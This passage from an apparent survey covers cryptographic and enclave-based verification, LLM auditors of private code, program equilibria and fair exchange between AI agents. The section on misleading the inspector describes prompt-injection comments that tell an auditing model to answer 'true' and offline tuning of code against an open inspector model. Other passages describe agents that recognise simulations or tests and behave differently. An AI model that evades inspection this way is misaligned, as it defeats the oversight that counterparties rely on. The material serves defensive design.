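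FHE requires less communication, because B can compute alone after receiving the encrypted input. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running a language model with 8 billion parameters on 128 encrypted tokens in 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds for an adapted version of an earlier method on the same hardware. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token when generating text with the same model. The table compares these figures with an enclave system, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which lets a model answer questions about several parties' private records.

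| Method | What the system computed | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, two parties | One run of a very small network, without network delay | 0.07 to 0.13 s | *Federated Inference* |
| MPC, three parties (historical) | One token from a 7-billion-parameter model | about 5 min | *From Models to Services* |
| FHE | One token from Llama-3-8B | about 1.6 min | *Cachemir* |
| FHE | One pass of Llama-3-8B over 128 tokens | about 6 min | Fan and colleagues |
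| Enclave | One query to a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 1.9 to 3.2 s | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* |
| Enclave, with a check for leaked information | The same query | 10.5 to 11.8 s | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* |

The enclave also spent about a minute measuring each model, but only had to do this once.

Suppose B runs a language model on A's encrypted program, and the first token of the answer is the verdict. The FHE figures are for 128 tokens, or around a dozen lines of code. If the time grew in proportion to length, a program of 10,000 tokens would take about 8 hours. It would probably take longer, because a language model compares tokens with each other and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Fan and colleagues assume that the server, here B, follows the protocol, so their system would not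 stop B from asking a different question.

At present, MPC and FHE are therefore practical for checks that need little computation, such as testing whether a budget covers a price or a hidden value matches a commitment, counting the categories two datasets share, or computing the output of a very small network. Bicakci suggests running the language model in an enclave and using MPC or FHE only for small sensitive steps, such as adding up scores.

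### A language model as the inspector

A language model can attempt judgements that can't be reduced to arithmetic, such as whether a file contains what its description promises. Shumailov and colleagues propose using a capable model as the trusted third party, provided it keeps no memory of what it reads and can send out only approved answers. Both sides agree beforehand on the model, its exact instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The instructions serve as the agreed public check from the FHE protocol, written in ordinary language. In one example, a regulator and a business agree to ask whether the business stores private user data unsafely, and the model may answer only "YES" or "NO".

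In the dataset exchange, A and B could ask the model whether A's file consists of real customer records or filler, or whether A's agent contains any code that sends B's data elsewhere. The second answer would cover only the code the model read, so A's owner could still copy the data outside that program.

#### Linking the verdict to the program that runs

B needs to know that the inspector read the same code that A runs. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) links the inspected code to the running code with two public programs that run in enclaves.

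1. The *builder* receives A's private source code and compiles it. The hardware signs a report containing the hash of the source and the measurement of the resulting program.
2. The *auditor* receives the same source and tests it. The hardware signs a second report containing the hash of the source, the audit settings and the verdict. The settings are public and include any instructions given to a language model.
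3. When A's agent runs, B requests an ordinary hardware report. It checks that the agent's measurement matches the one in the builder's report, and that both earlier reports contain the same source hash and build settings.

B learns that the running program came from source code that received this verdict, but can't see the source or the program. B has to trust the builder and auditor, but can inspect them because they are public. Imamura recommends that a neutral party host them, because with physical access A could forge a verdict or B could steal A's code.

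A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclaves in principle, but Imamura considers it impractical for a large audit. Imamura's prototype ran a syntax check and Bandit, a security scanner for Python code, but did not run a language model. The verdict doesn't cover libraries that the program loads later from the machine it runs on, so B has to check those separately.

A can also run many audits and show B only the favourable ones. This matters especially with a language model because its answers can vary between runs. If a dishonest program has a 5% chance of passing each time, 60 attempts give it about a 95% chance of passing at least once. Imamura advises B to prescribe the audit settings instead of accepting whatever A presents. Fixing the model's randomness doesn't fully solve the problem, because A can add a harmless comment to its code and try again. B could require a public log of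 every audit, or have the auditor accept only one submission per exchange.

#### How often the inspector is wrong

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tests a language model as an auditor of private code. A second language model, working for the party that wants the audit, breaks a broad question into narrower ones. The auditor reads the files it needs and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks anything else. Each answer carries at most 2 bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. This protects model weights or a 256-bit key, but not a reservation price with 2²⁰ possible values, which contains only 20 bits. To protect such secrets, A would need a much lower limit or the right to approve each question, which Rowstron mentions as an easy extension.

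Rowstron ran the system on 21 published research projects, treating their public code as if it were private. The audits covered five questions. Two were whether the code implements the project's paper and whether there is good evidence that it produced the paper's results. The others were about completeness, general quality and correct use of cryptography. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

| Test | Result |
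|---|---|
| First two questions, correct paper | 37 of 42 answers were "yes", and the other five looked correct on inspection |
| First two questions, wrong paper chosen at random | All 42 answers were "no" |
| Other three questions, asked again with the wrong paper | 18 of 63 answers changed |
| Comparison with Gemini CLI, a coding agent that could read everything | 11 of 105 answers differed |

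The auditor distinguished matching from non-matching code very well. When Rowstron tried it on an unfinished version of his own system, it found that the code did not yet enforce the paper's limits on questions. This kind of check would be hard to express as an algebraic rule.

The answers to the other three questions should not depend on which paper the model received, but 29% of them changed. One of these questions, whether the code uses cryptography correctly, resembles those B would ask, and its answer changed for 8 of the 21 projects. For one project, the auditor reported that the code was complete, while Gemini CLI found source files without any working logic. For another, the auditor reported insecure home-made cryptography, while Gemini CLI found correct use of a standard library.

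The comparison with Gemini CLI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both systems used the same underlying model and might share mistakes, and because Gemini CLI saw the auditor's verdicts. Rowstron did not check every answer by hand. The hardware protection was emulated, and the auditor sent the code it read to an outside model provider, so the test measured the quality of the audit more than its privacy.

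B can still use the 21 wrong papers to judge roughly how much to trust a verdict. Since none of them received a false "yes", B can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar cases is below about 13%. If 20% of the agents B meets are honest, as in the earlier example, and 13% of the others also pass, a favourable verdict raises B's confidence that an agent is honest to about 66%. This is enough for the original dataset game, but not for the version that requires 83%.

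#### Code written to mislead the inspector

None of the code in Rowstron's tests was written to fool the auditor, but a dishonest A would try to fool it. A could put a comment in its source telling the model to ignore errors and answer "true", a form of *prompt injection*. It could also give a reassuring name and a false description to a function that keeps B's data.

Rowstron accepts that the auditor cannot avoid reading injected instructions. Before the audit starts, the system makes A commit to the hash of every file, so A cannot change its files in response to the questions. It also makes A sign a record of everything the auditor reads, which preserves any injected instruction as evidence. B can also ask whether the files contain signs of prompt injection. But the detailed record stays with A or under A's encryption key, so B may have to go to court to obtain it. In the dataset game,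 B would by then have given away its data.

Bicakci's system for evaluating grant applications cleans documents before the model reads them. It removes hidden text and invisible characters, flags phrases that look like instructions, and records what it finds. A similar step for code could delete comments and replace variable names with neutral ones. It could not remove a misleading program structure, or text that the program needs to work.

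A can also prepare its attack in private. To verify the inspector, B needs to know which model and instructions it uses. Shumailov and colleagues note that, in practice, running such a system in an enclave limits it to open models, and that attackers can use an open model to develop misleading inputs offline. A can run the same inspector on its own machine, change its code until the verdict is favourable, and submit only the final version. The 13% error rate would then no longer apply. If every dishonest agent could do this, B's confidence after a favourable verdict would return to 20%.

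B should therefore avoid asking the model anything that an exact program can decide. Shumailov and colleagues asked an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to check whether colourings of small graphs gave connected points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote correct code for the same check more often. Imamura's auditor can also accept a private mathematical proof from A and run a standard proof checker on it. For example, A could prove that its hidden code always releases the key after valid evidence from B. The checker follows fixed logical rules, so no comment in the code can make it accept a false step. B then needs the language model only for matters of judgement, such as whether A's file contains what A described.

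## Exchanging proofs when each side waits for the other

Suppose A and B have each put a gate in front of their dataset, and each can prove it. They can still get stuck when each gate's rule is to release its data if the other gate will, because neither rule can be evaluated until the other has been. Timing is a separate problem, because one side has to send the key to its dataset first, and the other can then stop responding without sending its own.

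Programs can remove the circularity. A and B cannot fully solve the timing problem by themselves, but they can make the remaining risk small or bring in a third party.

### Gates that recognise each other

The circularity is clearest when each gate checks the other's measurement. Suppose A writes the hash of B's gate into its own gate's code, so that its gate deals only with B's, and B does the same with the hash of A's gate. Adding B's hash changes A's code and therefore A's hash. B must then update its gate, which changes the hash A just recorded, and so on forever. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) compares several solutions.

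The simplest approach is for A and B to run the same public gate, G. Each copy requests a hardware report about itself, reads its own measurement from it, and accepts a counterpart only if the counterpart's report shows the same measurement, so the code doesn't need to contain a hash. This is Tennenholtz's copy check, applied to a short program instead of a whole agent. G must contain the code for both sides of the deal, and a setting in the report shows which side a copy is playing. B should confirm from G's code that this setting cannot change later and that G acts on it.

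If the gates differ, each can load a list of accepted hashes after the hardware has measured its code, so the list does not affect the measurement. Imamura describes a platform called Decent that works this way. A program on Decent accepts a peer only if the peer's hash is on the program's own list and the peer has an identical list. Somebody still has to judge the programs that the hashes identify. An Amazon guide suggests a database in which a minimum number of authorised signers approve each hash, so A and B must trust the signers.

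*MAGE* (2020) lets enclaves in a group calculate each other's measurements without a list from outside. Every enclave loads the same shared section last. For each member, this section stores the half-finished hash of everything that member loaded earlier. Any enclave can therefore calculate another's measurement by continuing its hash over the shared section. The members never see each other's code, so A could take part with a secret program. But B would then know only the program's hash, and would need an inspector or a certificate to find out what the program does.

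Imamura's own method gives each program the other's full source code. It uses a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, which implies that a programmer can always write a program with access to its own text. Both gates carry the same block of data, from which either can rebuild the source code of both. To get B's hash, A's gate rebuilds B's source and computes the hash from it. In a test on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, this took about 0.07 seconds when hashing the source was enough, and about 7 seconds when the enclave also had to build B's program image. A larger program would take longer. The method suits two public gates with different code, but not agents whose code is meant to stay private. In the current software, changing either program changes both, so A and B would have to update together.

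### Gates that predict each other

A hash identifies a program, but someone still has to work out how that program behaves. Instead of relying on a hash, a program can examine its counterpart's behaviour directly, by running the counterpart or proving something about it.

If A's program decides whether to share by running B's, and B's decides by running A's, the simulations never end. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that, with a small probability ε, shares without running the other program, and otherwise runs it and copies the result. If both sides use it, the chain ends at the first copy that shares without running the other, and every copy above it then shares too. With ε = 0.01, a chain contains 99 simulations on average.

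Two such programs always share with each other, and neither owner gains by switching. Suppose B submits a program that shares with probability *p* when it faces A's. A's program then shares with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Since receiving data is worth 3 and giving data away costs 1, B's average payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

With ε = 0.01, B's average payoff is 0.03 if it always withholds and 2 if it always shares. The drawback for A is small, since it loses 0.01 on average against a program that always withholds.

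The calculation assumes that B's program cannot distinguish a simulation from the real exchange. If it could, it would share in simulations and withhold in the real exchange, just as a model that recognises a test can change its behaviour to pass. To prevent this, A would have to give the simulated copy the same kind of inputs, clock and random numbers as the real one.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation works even when the counterpart is a large neural network about which nobody can prove much. It can fail with three or more players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.98 more on average when ε = 0.01, and the total can grow without end. Simulating only one randomly chosen player doesn't always help, because a program that sees that player withhold can't tell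 whether the player is cheating or punishing someone else. They solve this by giving all programs a shared random sequence that fixes how deep the simulations go. They also prove that, without shared randomness, simulation cannot support every outcome Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

The main difficulty for A and B is that simulating the counterpart requires a runnable copy of it. A would have to give B its model, or both would have to put their models in an enclave. If each agent were a language model, an average of 99 simulations would also take a lot of computation.

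Proof search, the method of "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", requires the counterpart's source code but does not have to run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives conditions under which two different proof-seeking programs share with each other. Each program must share whenever it finds a suitable proof within its length limit. That limit must increase with the length of the counterpart's code, because longer code takes longer to reason about. The limits must also be large enough, but the theorem does not give a practical figure.

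A proof-seeking program may also meet one that uses random simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains how to prove facts about a program that makes random choices, by treating the random bits as an input. If ε is 1/128, one of the 128 possible settings of the first seven bits makes the simulating program share without simulating the other program. To prove that the simulating program has a 127/128 probability of withholding from a program that always withholds, it is enough to prove that it withholds for each of the other 127 settings.

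The table compares the methods.

| Method | What each side needs from the other | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same public gate | A report with the same measurement | Both must agree on one program |
| List of accepted gates | A hash, and a reviewer or the code behind it | One bad entry admits a program that withholds |
| Calculating each other's hashes, as in *MAGE* | A half-finished hash | The hash does not show what the program does |
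| Rebuilding each other's source | Full source code of the gate | A change to one gate can force a change to both |
| Simulation | A copy that can run | The copy may expose secrets or recognise the simulation |
| Proof search | Source code | The search can fail on complicated code |

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different developers may build incompatible versions. The same public gate addresses the secrecy objection because A and B reveal only code they have already published, but the developers still have to agree on the gate.

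### Disclosing a secret only to an agent that will not misuse it

So far, A and B have needed to know only each other's rules. Sometimes an agreement also depends on private facts, and neither side wants to disclose its own before the other has committed to using them well. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with devices that make both a player's move and what it discloses depend on the other players' devices.

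The previous section's example of two countries, where inspecting one army would also expose its weak point, shows why this helps. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) work through the bargaining in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of their paper. The following numbers are chosen to fit their formulas. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and country 2 can accept or fight. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, so fighting is worth 0.2 or 0.6 to it. Country 1 considers the two cases equally likely.

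If country 1 offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 0.8. A strong country 2 fights, and country 1 gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Country 1's average is 0.5. If country 1 offers 0.6, both types accept and it keeps 0.4. It therefore offers 0.2, and there is a war whenever country 2 is strong.

If a strong country 2 admitted inspectors, country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6 but also attack the weak point. If the attack reduces country 2's payoff by 0.3, disclosure leaves it with 0.3, less than the 0.6 it would get from war, so it refuses the inspection.

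With a conditional device, country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1's device commits to offering 0.7 and leaving the weak point alone. If country 2 is strong, it gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. The inspection is still necessary, because a weak country 2 would otherwise get the higher offer by claiming to be strong.

If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would not need a conditional device. A strong country would prove its strength, and country 1 would infer that a silent opponent was weak. Economists call this *unravelling*. A zero-knowledge proof could allow this selective disclosure if the private fact is stored in a form that a proof can cover, such as a signed record. DiGiovanni and Clifton think AI agents may face the same problem as the countries when disclosure means sharing source code or the weights of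 a neural network whose parts are not cleanly separated.

Being able to prove a single fact does not always lead to disclosure either. In another of their examples, two firms bid for a good, both pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, a firm with valuation *s* bids *s*²/2, and neither firm discloses its valuation even though it could prove it. A firm that values the good at 0.8 bids 0.32 and wins 80% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32.

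The firms would do better if both disclosed their valuations, the one with the higher valuation bid a token amount, and the other bid nothing. The same firm would then get almost 0.64. The disclosures must be verified, because a firm with a low valuation would otherwise exaggerate. They must also be conditional, because a firm that discloses alone has no guarantee that its rival will keep to the token bids. Whoever collects the bids would lose nearly all of the revenue.

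#### The theorem

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player submits a device made up of two rules. One chooses the player's move, and the other decides which other players learn the player's private information. Both rules can depend on the other players' devices. A player can refuse to disclose information, but any disclosure is true.

The theorem identifies the average payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium. They are exactly the payoffs that meet two conditions:

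- Some joint plan produces them. The plan can depend on everyone's private information and on a shared random signal.
- Each player gets at least its *floor*. This is the most the player could secure if the others did their worst to it while keeping their own private information from it.

Every efficient outcome that respects the floors is therefore possible. A result of this type is called a *folk theorem*.

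To see why, suppose a plan meets both conditions and every player submits a device that recognises the agreed set of devices. If all the devices match, everyone discloses and follows the plan. If one player's device differs, the others disclose to each other but not to that player, and choose the moves that hurt it most. That player then gets at most its floor, and the plan would have given it at least that much, so nobody gains by submitting a different device. Conversely, a player who got less than its floor could do better with a device that ignores the others and makes its best move.

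The punishment includes keeping the deviating player uninformed, because a player who knew the others' secrets might get more than its floor. The punishers do not need to know that player's secret. In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013), players could not verify each other's private information, so the plan also had to ensure that nobody had a reason to lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because their devices disclose only true facts.

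#### The program

The devices in the theorem avoid circularity by recognising particular devices, which makes them as brittle as the copy check. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a program that responds to what its counterpart does. It extends Oesterheld's simulation method and has two jobs:

- **Deciding whether to disclose.** With probability ε, it discloses without looking. Otherwise it runs the counterpart's program and discloses if the counterpart would disclose and follow the plan. It also discloses to a counterpart that discloses and is carrying out a punishment.
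- **Choosing a move.** It usually runs the counterpart's program to see whether it would disclose, and punishes if not. If the counterpart would disclose, the program follows the plan without looking further with probability ε, and otherwise follows it only if the counterpart would.

All the programs use the same random numbers, so copies at the same depth of simulation skip the check together. A program has no access to its own depth, because otherwise it could cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real run.

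The program is certain to end, but it may take a long time. Both jobs finish only if two successive levels skip the check, which has a probability of ε² for any given pair. This takes about 10,000 levels on average with ε = 0.01, and about 110 with ε = 0.1. Each level can run the counterpart on both jobs, so the number of runs could double at every level unless the software stores and reuses results.

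Skipping the check gives a cheater a small chance of avoiding punishment. If *u* is the largest payoff in the game, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no player can raise its average payoff by switching programs by more than

*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1).

For *u* = 3 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 3 × (1/0.9801 − 1), or about 0.06, where 0.9801 is the probability that neither of the first two levels skips the check. Raising ε to 0.1 makes the program faster but also easier to exploit, because the limit rises to 0.70.

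In the dataset game, a program that always withholds would get at most about 0.06 in total, compared with 2 for sharing, so withholding would not be tempting. The error matters more in games where the plan's payoff is only slightly higher than the punishment's.

DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that agents from different developers may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. The agents also have to settle on one plan when several seem fair. To keep private information out of the shared code, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating it from the code that governs strategy. A gate provides this separation.

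### Why a proof can go first and the data cannot

If A sends its data first, B does best to keep the data and send nothing back, as when the two agents take turns. If A first sends a proof of its conditional rule, B gains nothing by leaving, because A has revealed only that it runs this rule and may want to trade. B can send the same kind of proof in return just as safely.

It can be enough for one side to use a conditional rule. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitment to Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining in the 1950s, and describes a 1971 book by Howard in which only one player at a time can condition on the other's action. In the dataset game, A proves its rule and B sends its data without any gate. There is no circularity because B's move does not depend on A's. But B then carries all the risk, since it gets −1 if A's proof was false or if A's owner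 switches off the gate after receiving B's data.

Giving both agents a gate does not remove this last danger, since each owner can still cut the connection. Suppose A and B had a perfectly fair protocol, in which neither could end up ahead by stopping early, and B sends the last message. B could stop just before sending it, having already received everything it was due. Because the protocol is fair, A must have everything by then too, so the last message is unnecessary. By the same argument, the message before it is unnecessary, and so on back to the first. But A and B cannot exchange data without sending messages, so no such protocol exists.

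#### Cleve's limit

This argument leaves open whether a protocol could be almost fair, for example by making random choices. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) studies a closely related problem, in which two computers exchange messages to agree on a random bit. A perfectly fair exchange of secrets would solve it. Each computer would commit to a random bit, they would exchange the bits fairly, and the result would be 1 if the bits differed and 0 if they matched. If the exchange failed, neither would have learned anything about the other's bit, and the honest computer could choose a random result on its own.

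Cleve proved that when two computers try to generate a shared random bit, one of them can always bias the result. At every point in the protocol, each computer has a fallback bit that it would output if the other stopped responding. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent, so they match only by chance. After the last message, they always match. The agreement must therefore increase at some point, and there one computer's fallback bit reflects the result better than the other's. If that computer is cheating, it can continue when its fallback bit is the one it is programmed to favor and quit otherwise, which biases the other computer's output toward that bit.

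In an *r*-round protocol where the computers always agree when both are honest, one of them can cheat and shift the other's chance of getting a particular bit by at least 1/(8*r* + 2). This minimum is about 1.2 percentage points for 10 rounds and 0.12 for 100. More rounds can reduce the bias but never remove it. Cleve described a protocol whose bias is proportional to 1/√*r*, and cryptographers later found one that comes within a factor of about two of his limit. Cleve noted that security with a small remaining bias is enough for many purposes, including the exchange of secrets.

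In Cleve's attack, the cheater follows the protocol until it quits. B's owner can do the same by cutting the connection, even after a check that B's gate runs the right code. An enclave makes it harder for the owner to choose when to quit, because it hides the gate's intermediate results.

Suppose the two gates exchange encrypted messages of equal length for 100 rounds, with A's gate sending first in each. The gates secretly choose one round at random to carry the real keys and fill the others with dummies. Each gate keeps the messages it receives hidden from its owner until the exchange ends or breaks off. If B's owner blocks a reply, B gains only if that round carried the real keys, which has a 1% chance. B loses nothing by blocking the last reply, so A should expect it. A's average payoff then falls from 2 to 1.97.

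#### Gradual release and outside help

Without enclaves, A and B can release their keys gradually. *Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) mentions an early method of this kind by Luby, Micali and Rackoff, in which two parties jointly toss a biased coin and use it to exchange secret keys. In a simpler version, A and B take turns revealing one bit of their 128-bit keys, with a proof that each bit is genuine. If B stops, it is at most one bit ahead, so A needs at most twice as many guesses as B to find the rest.

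This is fair only if both sides have similarly fast computers. Suppose B stops the exchange when it has 2⁶⁰ guesses left to try and A has 2⁶¹. If B can make a trillion guesses per second and A can make a billion, B can try all of its guesses in about 13 days, while A needs about 73 years.

A third party can remove the difficulty rather than just reduce it. Cleve extended his theorem to larger groups and showed that no protocol is secure if half or more of the participants may cheat. Earlier protocols were already secure against any smaller number of cheaters. With only A and B, one cheater is half the group, but adding an honest third party, C, makes one cheater a minority.

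C can hold both keys in escrow, but then every exchange depends on C being available. In *optimistic* fair exchange, A and B instead exchange the keys directly and call on C only if something goes wrong. Each agent first gives the other its key in a locked form that only C can open. If one agent then stops responding, the other can take the locked keys to C.

### The whole exchange, message by message

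In the dataset game, A and B each run the public gate G in an enclave at a provider the other accepts. Each copy of G holds its owner's dataset and has generated the key that encrypts that dataset. C publishes a key for locking messages. If C receives both locked keys from one session, it opens both and sends each side the other's key; otherwise, it opens neither.

| Step | Message | What A knows afterwards | What B knows afterwards |
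|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B exchange nonces and a session identifier | B may want to trade | A may want to trade |
| 2 | A sends the hardware report on its copy of G | Nothing new | A's gate follows the public rule and holds the file with the stated hash |
| 3 | B sends the report on its copy | The same about B's gate and file | Nothing new |
| 4 | Each gate sends its encrypted file | A has B's file but cannot read it | B has A's file but cannot read it |
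| 5 | A's gate sends A's key, locked for C | Nothing new | C will open A's key if it also gets B's |
| 6 | B's gate sends B's key, locked for C | A can get B's key even if B goes silent | Nothing new |
| 7 | A's gate sends A's key directly | Nothing new | B can read A's data |
| 8 | B's gate sends B's key directly | A can read B's data | Nothing new |

In this sequence, G releases the key once it holds a valid locked key from another copy of G in the same session. This rule is no longer circular, because B's gate can produce that locked key without first predicting what A's gate will do. A's gate can safely send its locked key in step 5 because C will not open it alone.

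If either agent stops during the first four steps, neither can read the other's data and both get 0. If B stops after step 5, A can ask C to cancel the session, unless B has already given C both locked keys, in which case A gets B's data anyway. Only A can cancel, because B could otherwise read A's data after step 7 and cancel before A reached C. If B stops after step 7, A gives C both locked keys and receives B's key, so B's owner gains nothing by blocking the last message.

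C handles only the keys. A and B send the encrypted files directly to each other, so C cannot read the data unless it also obtains those files. But C could help B cheat by opening only A's key, and if C is offline when B stops after step 7, A has no remedy. C should therefore be independent of both agents, and it could itself be a public program in an enclave.

If A's dataset has a sensitive description, such as one that names its suppliers, A can leave it out of step 2. After step 3, A's gate can send the description to B's gate, which hides it from B's owner until it has sent B's description to A's gate. If B's owner blocks that last message, A could still reveal its description without receiving B's, but an agent that refuses to run G learns nothing about A's description.

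C does not protect B against a false hardware report. If A forged the report in step 2, it can lock a worthless key in step 5. C will open it as promised, and A will get B's data in return. B must therefore still allow for a false claim when setting *q*, the probability it assigns to A's claim being true, while the risk that A stops halfway now depends on C.

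## What cooperation these proofs can support

The protocol above makes it reasonably safe for A and B to share, but they may still not share, because mutual withholding remains an equilibrium however good the proofs are. The outcome depends on which programs the owners choose and how much each program learns about the other. Researchers have studied this with simulations of small programs, experiments on language models, and economic models.

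### How much the programs must know

Duclaux and colleagues simulated the owners' choice with exactly the payoffs of the dataset game. Each owner picks one of eight programs.

| Program | When it shares |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent would share with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent would withhold from DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent would share with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
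| EBot | If the opponent would withhold from DefectBot and share with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | If it can prove that the opponent will share with it |
| CupodBot | Unless it can prove that the opponent will withhold from it |

DupocBot is the "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation" program. When the programs can read each other's code, the game has three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, both owners always share and get 2. In the second, both always withhold and get 0. In the third, both pick at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, which leads to mutual sharing 11 times out of 18 and an average payoff of 1.5.

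Every fully cooperative equilibrium includes DupocBot, because DupocBot deters defection. If B plays CooperateBot two-thirds of the time and DupocBot one-third, A averages 3 × 2/3 = 2 by playing DefectBot, the same as from mutual cooperation. If DupocBot's share of this mixture were any smaller, A would do better with DefectBot.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with a random mixture of the eight programs, to find out which equilibrium a population would settle into. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 populations ended with every program sharing. When the researchers added two programs that each withhold from one particular proof-searching program and share with all others, 97.5% of populations ended that way.

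They then gave the programs less exact information about their opponents. Instead of the opponent's code, a program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might face, with higher probabilities for those close to the real one. One set of signals measures closeness by how often two programs behave alike, and another by how few edits turn one program's code into the other's. The *transparency* of a signal is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that it removes, from 0 to 1. Each program also has a caution level, the confidence threshold it must reach before it shares.

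The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every population ended in mutual withholding at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Mutual withholding remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population settled there above the threshold.

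There were three exceptions, all with signals about behaviour and below the threshold. They occurred at a transparency of 0.03 for caution 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 for caution 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 for caution 0.9. In these cases the populations never settled but cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot. On average, both sides shared in about 20% of encounters.

The single thresholds in the table also depend on the assumption that a program cannot prove, within its length limit, that another program's equally long search will fail. Whether it can is an unsolved question in logic. If it can, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in separate bands of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

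A proof can support cooperation with much less transparency than the table suggests, because the simulated signals blur all eight programs equally. A signal that reveals only whether the opponent is DupocBot removes about 18% of the uncertainty, since seven programs remain possible after a "no". Under the simulation's rules, two DupocBots with this signal would share even at a caution of 1, because each could identify the other, and an owner who switched programs would get at most 0. The blurred signals supported this only at a transparency of 1. A's gate claim is similarly narrow, since it reveals almost nothing about A except the fact that B needs.

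### When agents know only how similar they are

Even without proofs, two agents may know that they make decisions in similar ways, for example because one company trained both. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, showed that a single number measuring the difference between two agents can be enough for them to cooperate. In their simplest example, each owner submits a threshold, and the agent shares if the measured difference is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. Their illustrative payoffs are those of the dataset game with 1 added to each, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

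If both owners submit a threshold of 1, the measured difference never exceeds 1 and both agents always share. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap between the thresholds becomes 0.1. A's agent then shares 80% of the time and B's agent 90% of the time, so A's average payoff is 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9 instead of 2. Withholding more often makes A's agent less similar to B's, so B's agent also shares less.

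Oesterheld and colleagues proved that one number, if it measures the difference between agents in a suitable way, can support every outcome that full transparency supports. Finding those outcomes by training is harder. They had neural networks play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are themselves complicated functions that a network must learn. Mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs where each network trained only to do well against the other, the average score was −5.26. In 28 further runs, they first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. The average score in these runs was −2.77, and 26 of them ended in partial cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, but less once they trained against each other.

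Language models also respond to similarity scores, even when no evidence supports the scores. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and collected ten decisions per setting. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, never cooperated at 0% but always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

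Many models treated the similarity score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. In the dataset game, whether A should share then depends on what the opponent does when it doesn't make the same choice as A. If the opponent withholds in that case, sharing is better when similarity exceeds one third. If it does the opposite of A, similarity has to exceed two thirds. Some decision theorists reject this argument because A's choice does not cause the opponent's.

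Kundu and colleagues also told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how an agent will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. A could therefore exploit many of these models by announcing a high score. Models that judged similarity for themselves, by reading another model's answers and reasoning, gave high scores even on difficult exam questions where the answers often differed.

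When the scores came from comparing the models' answers to moral or personality questions, the models earned about 72% of the best possible joint payoff. Kundu and colleagues rank this just above using a mediator and below binding contracts. The comparison is rough because the figures for the other methods come from an earlier study that used somewhat different models.

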